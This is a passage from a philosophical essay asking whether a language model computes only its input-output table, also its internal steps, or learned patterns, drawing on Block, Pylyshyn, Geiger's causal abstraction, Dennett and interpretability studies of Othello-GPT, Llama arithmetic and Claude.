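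The rest of the distribution may matter a good deal for further training. Dong and colleagues trained both students further in the same way, rewarding correct answers. The on-policy student's average score rose from 37.02 to 59.18, and the other student's rose from 37.75 to 47.48. Dong and colleagues suggest that the on-policy student may have improved more because it matched the teacher's distribution more closely and retained more variety in its choices.

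*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (October 2026) reports a similar partial success for models that read images as well as text. On 100 questions about charts, distillation reduced the student's average divergence per token from 0.47 to 0.23. (This measure differs from the table's, so the numbers aren't comparable.) Such figures can mislead, because a student that starts repeating itself becomes easy for the teacher to predict, and so can appear closer to the teacher on some measures while becoming useless (*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, 2026). Testing how well the student predicts the teacher's text avoids this problem.

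These results make it harder to say that a student can keep a teacher's knowledge in a new form. Strictly speaking, a student that agrees with its teacher 94% of the time has a different map. To say that it has *nearly* the same one, we need to choose a measure of closeness and decide which inputs matter. The two measures in the table rank the students in opposite orders, and the maps themselves don't determine which measure to use.

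The experiments don't refute the view either. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a distilled version with half as many layers, on sentences containing number sequences such as 1, 2, 3. DistilGPT2 had dropped some of the components that GPT-2 used and combined the functions of others, but the models' outputs differed too. By the study's average figures, GPT-2 made the right next number about 450 times as likely as the last number in the sequence, while DistilGPT2 made it about 43 times as likely. Someone who holds the view can therefore say that the two models compute different things because their tables differ.

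*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains student models to match some of a teacher model's internal components as well as its outputs, and reports that they perform better than students trained on outputs alone. This suggests that the teacher's internals are useful for training, but it doesn't show whether a perfect copy of the input-output map would lack any part of the computation.

### Whether a table only restates the data

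The main objection to the first view is that a table only restates the behaviour to be explained. If a user asks why the two-token model continued 110 with 0, it doesn't help to say that the row for 110 gives 0 the higher probability.

Egan answers a version of this objection from the "new mechanists", philosophers who think explanations in neuroscience must describe the parts of a mechanism and how they interact. One of them, David Kaplan, says some mathematical models merely "save the phenomena". Egan replies that the planets do not compute Kepler's laws, which only describe their motion. Someone who gives a function-theoretic explanation of a device also claims that the device produces its behaviour by computing a function.

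That reply relies on something besides the map. Dates and planetary positions are also input-output pairs, and a table of them could be as complete as a table of sums. Egan treats the cases differently because she thinks the solar system has no cognitive ability that we need a mathematical function to explain. She may be right, but we can't learn from a table whether there is such an ability.

The parity example is a more direct reply because it shows that some claims about a map can explain its outputs. Saying that the two-token model "computes the parity of the last three digits" explains why 110, 011 and 101 all lead to 0. The description includes no steps, and whether it is true depends only on the map.

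But this seems to defend the short description more than the table. The rule and its eight rows specify the same pairs, but the rule provides the explanation. Egan herself says that a function-theoretic explanation specifies the function "intensionally", typically by giving an algorithm rather than a list of pairs.

Once the description matters, we need to know which one is right. Both "add the three digits and take the remainder after dividing by 2" and "answer 1 if exactly one or all three of the digits are 1" fit the eight rows. Someone who thinks the input-output map is all a model computes could prefer the shorter or more familiar description, but those reasons concern the people reading it rather than the model. Preferring the description that the model follows would mean giving up the view.

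Egan says that theorists sometimes offer an algorithm as an account of how a device in fact works. Her evidence is that they would change the algorithm if they learned that the device computed a different function. But that test only rules out algorithms with the wrong input-output table, so both parity rules would pass it.

The short description also differs from the table in content. "It computes parity" leaves out the model's six rows for shorter inputs and counts the probability on the wrong digit as error. Egan considers this an advantage of naming a function, because we can then say that a calculator dropped in water has made a mistake. A table of what a model does doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct outputs. If the model favoured 1 after 110, the table would include that and be just as complete.

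The reply is harder to use for a full-size language model, because nobody has a short description of its whole input-output map. "It predicts the next token of human text" describes the aim of its early training but leaves out where the model falls short. Most of Egan's examples use functions that mathematicians already understood, such as integration. Language models are probably more like another of her examples, a model of how people process sentences. It began as a standard textbook procedure, but its designer had to add so much to fit the way people use language that no familiar function describes the result.

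Wetzel's method searches for a short, readable formula that carries the same information as the output of a single unit, regardless of how the network calculates that output. He warns that a formula which only reproduces a network's outputs may not capture the features the network learned.

For a whole model such as Pythia-12b, the only exact description of the input-output map that anyone can write down is the weights and the program that runs them. Someone who holds that the map is all the model computes can accept this and treat the weights as one of many ways to specify the map. But this description is also the procedure that the model follows.

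## The view that a computation includes the steps that produce the output

People who think a computation includes its steps count the procedure a language model follows as part of what it computes. The best-known argument for looking at a system's steps is about intelligence, so it needs further premises to support a conclusion about computation.

### Block's argument about intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defines *psychologism* as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. This implies that two systems could be alike in everything they do, and everything they would have done given different inputs, while one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. The two systems could therefore match on every row of a complete lookup table, including rows that nobody has observed,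 and still differ in intelligence.

Block argues against a behaviourist who defines intelligence by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first revises the definition. He removes the judge because judges are easy to fool, as Joseph Weizenbaum showed with a two-hundred-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". He requires only a capacity to respond, because people who are paralysed or unwilling to talk can still be intelligent. The revised definition says that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what "sensible" means.

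Block's conversation machine meets this definition. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string, B. If the judge then types C, the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin with A, B, C. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. In a variant, they store a tree with a single reply to each remark. This is closer to a complete table because each conversation so far leads to one entry. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956.

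Block thinks the machine obviously has no intelligence of its own. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are excellent, but the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'. Block says a programmed machine would have its own intelligence, however, if engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

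The echo argument applies naturally to a device that looks up its outputs in a language model's complete table. Someone would have to run the model to fill in the table, so the device would echo the model as Block's machine echoes its programmers. This gives no reason to think the model itself is an echo.

### Ben-Yami's objection

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic lines that another man whispers to him. He thinks the example even supports a version of behaviourism, and he endorses Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

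Whether this works depends on what "behaviour" includes. If it means which sentences the machine types in reply to which remarks, Block can let the programmers write exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, and then any fault in the machine's replies is also a fault in hers. If it includes whether a speaker is really talking or only reciting, the machine does behave differently from Aunt Bertha, but nobody could find the difference in a transcript, because it is in where the sentences came from.

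Ben-Yami's comparison brings out a weakness in Block's reasoning. Psychologism is about a machine's internal processing, but the complaint that the machine only echoes its programmers is about its history. Block allows that the stored strings could have come into existence without programmers. A machine with those strings would process information just as the original does, but it wouldn't be echoing anyone. To call it unintelligent, Block needs his other reason, that the machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires. He suggests that richness may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more. People who already find the machine unintelligent will probably accept this, but the argument is weaker than the pun and the chess game make it seem.

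The objection can't distinguish a language model from a device that reads the model's complete table. Both give the same distribution for every input, so a behaviourist who looks only at outputs has to treat them alike.

### From intelligence to computation

Someone could accept Block's whole argument and still say that his machine computes the same thing as Aunt Bertha but does so unintelligently. We need two more premises to get from his conclusion to one about computation.

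One claim is that the differences in processing that matter for intelligence are differences of algorithm or representation, not, say, of chemistry. Block's examples fit this claim. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds work differently, as if their designer had made other engineering choices. For example, a program that draws inferences from English sentences could apply its rules directly to the English, or it could first translate the sentences into a logical notation, which would make the rules simpler but require an extra step.

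The other premise is that a system's algorithm is part of what it computes. Block writes as if this were true. He describes a computer that reproduces a philosopher's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body, and says it is computing particle trajectories, not doing philosophy. But people who define a computation by its mapping from inputs to outputs can reply that the computer does compute the philosopher's replies, and calculates trajectories in order to do so.

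The Martians also show that intelligence is a poor test for sameness of computation. Block insists that they are as intelligent as we are and that denying this would be chauvinism. This is consistent with psychologism, which requires only that *some* kinds of processing rule out intelligence. But if computations include their steps, humans and Martians compute differently even though both are intelligent.

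### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that cognition is computation, and that a theory of how people think therefore has to describe the procedure they follow as well as predict their answers. He called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, from an online course discussion at the University of Southampton, explains that strong equivalence requires the same internal states but not the same physiology, since different hardware can run the same program.

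The two multiplying chips are weakly but not strongly equivalent. As *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues, a system's outputs can't show which of the possible algorithms it uses. Pylyshyn therefore wanted other evidence, such as how long a system takes. A chip that adds one shifted copy at a time needs more steps to multiply by 7 (4 + 2 + 1) than by 8, while a memory chip reads any cell equally fast. Timing is less useful for studying language models, because a standard model does about the same amount of arithmetic for any two strings of the same length. But researchers can record and change everything inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

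Strong equivalence also needs a standard for when two programs are the same, and Blass and colleagues argue that no precise standard exists. Pylyshyn avoided this problem by fixing a system's *functional architecture*, which includes the basic operations it can perform in a single step. For example, whether the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method are the same program then depends on whether the machine can divide in one step. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* also gives the architecture a special role at Marr's algorithmic level.

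It is hard to know which operations to treat as basic in a language model. If they are single multiplications and additions, two models of different sizes never run the same program, however similar their methods. Larger operations, such as "compare these two digits", allow more useful comparisons, but someone has to show that the model performs them.

### Matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues propose a way to show this. They leave "algorithm" undefined and require only that it can be written as a *causal model*. This is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An *intervention* overrides one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at 0 whatever the values of the other variables.

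Suppose we want to know whether a detailed system *L* implements a simpler algorithm *H*. We need one translation, τ, from states of *L* to states of *H*, and another, ω, from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*. The requirement is that

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. Here *L*ᵢ is the system after the intervention, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the calculation has finished. We can intervene on the system, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention, make it on the algorithm and run that. Both routes have to end in the same place. If they do, *H* is a *causal abstraction* of *L*. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the two must agree on every row of the table, but they must also agree when someone changes the steps in between.

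### Three equality gates and a small network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the four-digit task described earlier. Their algorithm is a circuit with three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate *B*₁ compares *x*₁ with *x*₂, gate *B*₂ compares *x*₃ with *x*₄, and gate *C* compares *B*₁ with *B*₂ and outputs the answer. For the input 1011, *B*₁ is 0 and *B*₂ is 1, so *C* is 0.

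The network contains no gates. In its first layer, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0 if *x*₁ equals *x*₂, and otherwise one of them is 1. The units *h*₃ and *h*₄ do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The second layer then computes

*k*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)
*k*₂ = max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)
*k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂
*k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄,

and the output is

*y* = max(0, *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄).

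An output of 0 stands for the answer 1, and anything above 0 stands for the answer 0. For 1011, the first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is 0, as in the circuit.

We translate by grouping the units. The pair *h*₁, *h*₂ stands for *B*₁, which is 1 when the two units are equal. The pair *h*₃, *h*₄ stands for *B*₂ in the same way, and *y* stands for *C*. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

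If the input stays at 1011 but *B*₂ is held at 0, *C* in the circuit compares 0 with 0 and gives 1. The matching intervention on the network gives *h*₃ and *h*₄ unequal values, such as 1 and 0. The second layer then becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the sum for *y* is −1.98, so *y* is 0, which stands for the answer 1. Experimenters often take the new values from a run on another input, in this case 1010, and call the procedure an *interchange intervention*.

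We can leave each of the gates *B*₁ and *B*₂ alone, hold it at 0, or hold it at 1. That makes nine combinations, or 144 cases over the 16 inputs, and the circuit and the network agree in all of them.

### What the sixteen rows leave out

The first two columns below are a complete lookup table for both the circuit and the network. The other two columns, which are not part of that lookup table, give the output when someone holds one gate, or the matching pair of units, at 0.

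| Input | Output | Output with *B*₁ held at 0 | Output with *B*₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
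| 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some interventions have a counterpart in the two-column table. For instance, changing *x*₄ from 1 to 0 means reading row 1010 instead of row 1011. Holding *B*₂ at 0 has no counterpart there. Row 1010 does contain the right output, but reading that row amounts to changing *x*₄, and the intervention leaves all four digits unchanged.

A physical device that reads the table has its own parts: 16 cells that hold the outputs and a decoder that finds the row. Rewriting the cell for 1011 would change the output for only that input. Holding *B*₂ at 0 changes the output for eight inputs, the ones in which *x*₃ equals *x*₄. Making the same change in the device would require rewriting eight cells, and nothing in the device connects those eight more closely than any other eight.

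The table doesn't even show which digits the circuit compares. The output is 1 exactly when the input contains an even number of 1s, so the order of the digits makes no difference. Another circuit that compares *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄ therefore has the same 16-row table. But the two circuits can give different outputs when a gate is held at a fixed value. With the input 1011 and the second gate held at 0, the original circuit gives 1 and the other gives 0.

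Grouping the network's hidden units can't make the network match the rival. The inputs 0000 and 1100 both set every hidden unit to 0, but *x*₁ equals *x*₃ only in 0000, so no group of hidden units could stand for the rival's first gate. This is a definite fact about the network's steps that we can't get from the table.

People who identify the computation with the map can accept the fact and deny that it concerns the computation. They might say that nobody holds *B*₂ at 0 in normal use, so the interventions show only how the mechanism works. Geiger and colleagues can't refute this with their definition, because they assume from the start that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. But they do give a precise sense in which two systems with the same table can follow different procedures, without having to decide in general when two algorithms are the same.

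Their definition depends on which translations it allows. Training usually spreads information across many units, so simply grouping units often fails. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network that had learned a version of the equality task, researchers found the three-gate circuit only after a rotation, which replaces the units' values with weighted combinations of those values.

Looser translations can make the test too easy. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit in which one large gate takes all four digits and produces the answer at once, much as a table would. A side gate compares *x*₁ with *x*₂ but affects nothing. This circuit also counts as implementing the three-gate algorithm if interventions may replace the rules its parts follow. To "hold *B*₁ at 1", for example, someone sets the side gate to 1 and rewires the large gate to compare only *x*₃ with *x*₄. Geiger and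 colleagues accept this permissive definition, although the rewiring arguably puts the algorithm into the circuit. They place stricter demands on good explanations, such as predicting how a system will handle new inputs or further training. With no limit on translations, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so the view that computations include their steps needs some principled limit.

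### Evidence of representations in language models

Whether real language models have steps like these is an empirical question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether the models work entirely by memorising and looking things up, or partly by processing *representations*, internal states that stand in for features of the text or the world. Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal state a representation, which would make the answer trivial. Yetman therefore sets four conditions that are together sufficient:

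- the state carries information about a feature;
- the system can use that information;
- using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances;
- the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing factory. A person who uses the map to get around relies only on the information about the streets, so for that purpose the map represents the streets and not the ink.

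Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed moves such as A4 and E6, without the rules or any picture of the board. The model made legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. The team then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on ordinary games.

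Yetman infers that the model can't have been looking up its moves in a table of sequences it had seen. That is good evidence against the retrieval hypothesis, which is mostly what he means by a lookup table. It doesn't bear on the complete table, which also has rows for the sequences the model hadn't seen.

He also cites a less clear-cut experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a GPT model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the names. They also rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours the same, and the model scored 36%. That result would be hard to get from memorised pairs. The scoring was strict, since "wine" counted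 as wrong for "dark red", but the model still missed about two colours in three.

Yetman doesn't think behaviour can prove that a system has representations. A driver who finds her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. He therefore turns to methods for examining a model's internal activity. One such method uses a *probe*, a small network trained to predict a feature from the model's activations, the numbers its units produce during a pass. Nanda and colleagues (2023) successfully trained a simple probe to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty.

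A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something else. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance.

Interventions provide better evidence. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations to switch a square from "yours" to "mine", without changing the list of moves it had received. The model's predictions for the next move changed to fit the altered board. This is the same kind of test as holding *B*₂ at 0. Othello-GPT's complete table has a row for each list of moves, but no row for that list with one square switched partway through the calculation.

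Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often computes its next move before the board state, most likely because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. Othello-GPT is also not a model of human language, but Yetman cites work on one that is, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity in that model associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its original strength, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. Together, the experiments support Yetman's claim, which is only that representations drive some of what these models do.

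One part of Yetman's argument is mistaken. He equates lookup tables with finite-state machines, and says that language models are either finite-state machines without representations or something more powerful with them. But the counting argument shows that every model with fixed weights and a finite window is a finite-state machine, whatever happens inside it. The equality network can receive only 16 inputs, yet Geiger and colleagues treat *h*₃ and *h*₄ as jointly representing whether two things are the same. The evidence from interventions doesn't depend on Yetman's division, because a system can have a finite table and also have representations that affect its outputs.

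A model might also use something other than memorised cases or representations of the kind found in Othello-GPT. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT, an earlier language model from Google, often judged whether one sentence followed from another by checking whether it reused the other's words. This shortcut works on many common test sets but fails on sets designed to expose it. It applies to sentences the model has never seen, so it isn't a table of remembered sentences, but it isn't a grasp of logical consequence either. Yetman thinks that whether such a shortcut counts as a representation depends partly on the range of cases in which we expect the model to succeed.

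## The view that the right account is of learned patterns

A table row gives an output without showing where it came from, and people who think a computation includes its steps can object to that. But a full record of the steps on one input is hardly more helpful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that anyone can write down every calculation a network makes on an input *x*. If the output is *y*, this trace is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

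For the equality network with the input 1011, the trace reduces to nine numbers, the last of which is 0.01. These numbers determine the answer, but it is more useful to know that the first pair of digits differs and the second pair matches. A trace of Pythia-12b would contain roughly 24 billion multiplications and additions for each token of input.

According to the third view, an account of what a model computes should describe the patterns that different inputs have in common. A row of the table or a trace of the model's steps doesn't show these patterns, because each covers only one input. One such pattern is BERT's use of shared words to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Some patterns can be found in the input-output map and others only in the steps, so people can hold this view without settling the dispute between the other two.

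### Dennett's test for a real pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what makes a pattern real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, then flips some of the dots at random. Listing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the program flips 1% of the dots, we can instead give the rule and list about nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to specify any of the 900 positions, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. If the program flips half the dots, giving the rule saves no bits.

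Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. This makes patterns a matter of degree. The website Geometry Matters shows six checkerboard images with increasing amounts of noise. Each image takes 65 kilobytes uncompressed, but after compression they take 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

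As McAllister notes, Dennett also wanted real patterns to be *projectable*, meaning that they hold for new data. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. A five-cell shape called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where the glider will be without working out every cell, although the prediction fails if the glider hits something.

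For a language model, the complete table is equivalent to the dot-by-dot list. It leaves no new rows to predict, but people only ever have a sample of the table. A short rule that fits the sample can still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose someone has seen the two-token model continue 001, 011, 110 and 100 with 1, 0, 0 and 1. The parity rule fits all four rows, but so does "write the opposite of the middle digit". The two rules give different outputs for all four of the other windows.

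A short description is not enough either. If it were, we could stop at Pythia-12b's weights, which are already an enormously compressed form of its complete table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand. They think an explanation has to be a compression that helps someone understand.

### Patterns in short sequences of tokens

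The simplest patterns to look for in a model's outputs relate its predictions to nearby words. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He compared its predictions with those of rules based on *N*-grams, sequences of *N* tokens.

Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens, and it can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. Take the context "the tired dog". One rule finds every occurrence of "the tired dog" in the training data and counts what comes next. Another drops "tired" and searches for "the dog". A rule with a wildcard searches for "the", any token, then "dog", so it also finds "the brown dog". The counts give each rule a next-token distribution. (Nguyen puts the number of different rules at 378,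 but his own way of counting gives 610.)

On 100 new stories, the closest rule had the same top prediction as the model for 78% of tokens, or 79% with another measure of closeness. For a larger model on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. In one story, the model and the closest rule both predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word in the story was "climb". The rule matched a full stop, followed by any token and then "loved to".

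For each context, Nguyen compared every rule's prediction with the model's and kept the closest rule. This method can't be used to predict what the model will do, because it needs the model's prediction first. The table below shows how much this hindsight matters. The "fixed rule" always uses the longest ending of the context that occurs in the training data, so it doesn't need the model's prediction.

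| Most tokens a rule can use | Fixed rule | Closest ending of the context | Closest rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 65.6% | 78.0% |

If we choose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, a large enough set of rules will always contain one that matches. For example, the set could have one rule for each token in the vocabulary, of the form "always predict this token". Every prediction would then match one of the rules, but we would learn nothing from the match.

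We can use Dennett's test to estimate roughly how many bits the hindsight takes. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so 16 bits can identify any one. To record the model's top predictions with the fixed rule, we need one bit per token to mark whether the rule is right, and 16 more in the 43.3% of cases where it is wrong, which comes to about 8 bits per token. The closest rule is wrong in only 22% of cases, but we also need ten bits each time to identify which of the 610 rules it is, so the total is about 14.5. A better code would shorten both descriptions, but by this crude measure the fixed rule, with 56.7% agreement, describes the model in fewer bits than the set of 610 rules, with 78%.

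Nguyen himself says that his rules describe predictions without explaining them, and that an explanation would let us predict which rule applies. His other results rely less on hindsight. He trained five models on the same stories in different orders and looked for a single rule that fitted all five. Where the models agreed, some rule was usually close to their predictions, even for contexts that were rare in training. Early in training, a model's predictions moved closer to rules that use only a few tokens. Later they moved away from those rules but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven.

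He also thinks that the best models go well beyond rules like these, because writing a rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens. He suggests that rules about categories of words might do better. Later work on the insides of models supports both points. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models detect *N*-grams and learn their statistics. They also describe a feature that responds to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. A rule that can only keep, drop or ignore particular tokens can't single out that group.

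### Arithmetic by a collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns inside four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that matter, they used interchange interventions, replacing a part's values with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then kept the most important parts working normally and held everything else at its average activity. This reduced model scored 0.96 at favouring the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the score with every part at its average and 1 is the score of the intact model. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

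Many of these units respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. No single pattern gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three patterns. In the real models, each unit adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

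Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They use "algorithm" to mean a general method such as column addition. Adding up many small contributions is also an algorithm in the broader sense of a step-by-step procedure. People who think a computation includes its steps could therefore accept these findings and still want more detail about how the units interact.

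The team sorted the units with a program that checked whether each one responded to the problems that a given heuristic covers. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each of the four operations. The team then switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and generally fell less on problems that didn't fit. Some accuracy was expected to remain, because each problem relies on several heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen from the heuristics that applied to a problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

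The account explains the model's mistakes less well. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, though Nikankin and colleagues had expected that it might fail where too few applied. The heuristics pushed slightly less towards the right answer on the problems it got wrong, which seems to me only a partial explanation. The results may also depend on how these models divide up numbers. Llama3-8B receives 226 as one token, so it has no separate digits to line up in columns. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

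### Small tables inside a model

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture when the model adds numbers. For 36 + 59, some of the model's features estimate the sum, while others work out its last digit. The researchers call some of the last-digit features "lookup table" features. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit are together enough to give the answer, because if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

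A complete set of last-digit features would amount to a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The model would then contain a literal lookup table but would not be one itself, because other parts of the model would have to pick out the last digits, estimate the size of the sum and combine the results.

Engineers could design a multiplying chip along the same lines. The memory chip with 100 products alone can't multiply 36 by 59, because it has no cell for that pair. A larger chip could use it to look up 6 × 9, 3 × 9, 6 × 5 and 3 × 5, then shift the results and add 54, 270, 300 and 1,500 to get 2,124. With enough room for the digits, the same 100 cells would work for numbers of any length.

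Changing one entry can also affect more sums in a small table of this kind than in the complete table. Suppose a single entry handles 6 + 9 in either order, and someone makes it give 4 instead of 5. The change could affect 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In the complete table, each of those 200 sums has its own row, so changing one leaves the others as they were.

The evidence for this account of Claude is incomplete. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model, so other parts may also contribute to the sum.

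### The retrieval hypothesis as a claim about rare tasks

If models contain small tables and stored facts, the retrieval hypothesis might still be roughly right about most of what they do. In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft, Cunningham (2026) gives a version of the hypothesis that predicts a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. He thinks models have seen more data than any person but generalise less well, so they should be bad at rare tasks. Despite its name, the theory is not about the complete table.

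Cunningham's example is chess and "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. Someone who plays chess well will usually be only somewhat worse at chmess. He expects a typical language model to be far worse at it, because the model's skill comes mostly from imitating games of chess. This implies that the rarity of a task will predict models' failures better than people's, after allowing for how hard the task is.

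Cunningham adds that models can do a rare task if they can break it down into common ones. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is familiar. He uses the same idea to explain why models do worse on tasks that take people a long time, since a long task is more likely to contain a rare part. If each part had a 2% chance of being rare, a task with five parts would have about a 90% chance of containing no rare part, and a task with fifty parts about 36%. (He marks this passage as needing repair.)

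Success on new problems counts against the "only if" half of the theory. A model that proves an open conjecture can't have retrieved the whole proof from its training data. This is strong evidence against the version of the theory in which a model needs a precedent for the entire task. It is weaker evidence against the version in which it needs precedents only for the parts, because a new proof may consist of known techniques in a new order. But choosing and combining those techniques is a large part of the achievement, and the theory doesn't explain how a model does that.

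The allowance for familiar parts also makes the theory hard to test. If a model succeeds, a defender can always say that the parts were similar enough to something in training, and if it fails, that they weren't. To avoid this, someone would need to choose a measure of similarity before seeing the results. Chmess would be a fairer test than an open problem in mathematics, because we can compare how much worse models and people play when the rules change. The model must not have practised chmess, or chmess would no longer be rare for it.

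The comparison with people could be true even if the "if and only if" claim is false. A model might prove new theorems and still have its performance drop more than a person's on unfamiliar tasks. Othello-GPT, which made legal moves after training without a quarter of the game tree, and the colour-naming model, with its 34%, both showed some ability to handle new inputs. Neither result measures how a person with the same training would have done.

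Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model. They think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class retrieve or understand. Their hierarchy has passages memorised word for word, *N*-gram statistics and shallow heuristics at the bottom. The higher mechanisms are features that connect many descriptions of one thing, internal representations of facts about the world, and compact circuits that capture a principle. A model may use both higher and lower mechanisms on the same task, because the higher ones don't replace the lower ones.

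They also point to training runs in which a model seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly does well on new ones. Researchers call this "grokking" and have seen it in, for example, small models that learn modular addition. The model usually becomes simpler by several measures when this happens, as if it had replaced a long list with a rule. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only retrieve, but it doesn't show how much of a large model's ability developed in the same way.

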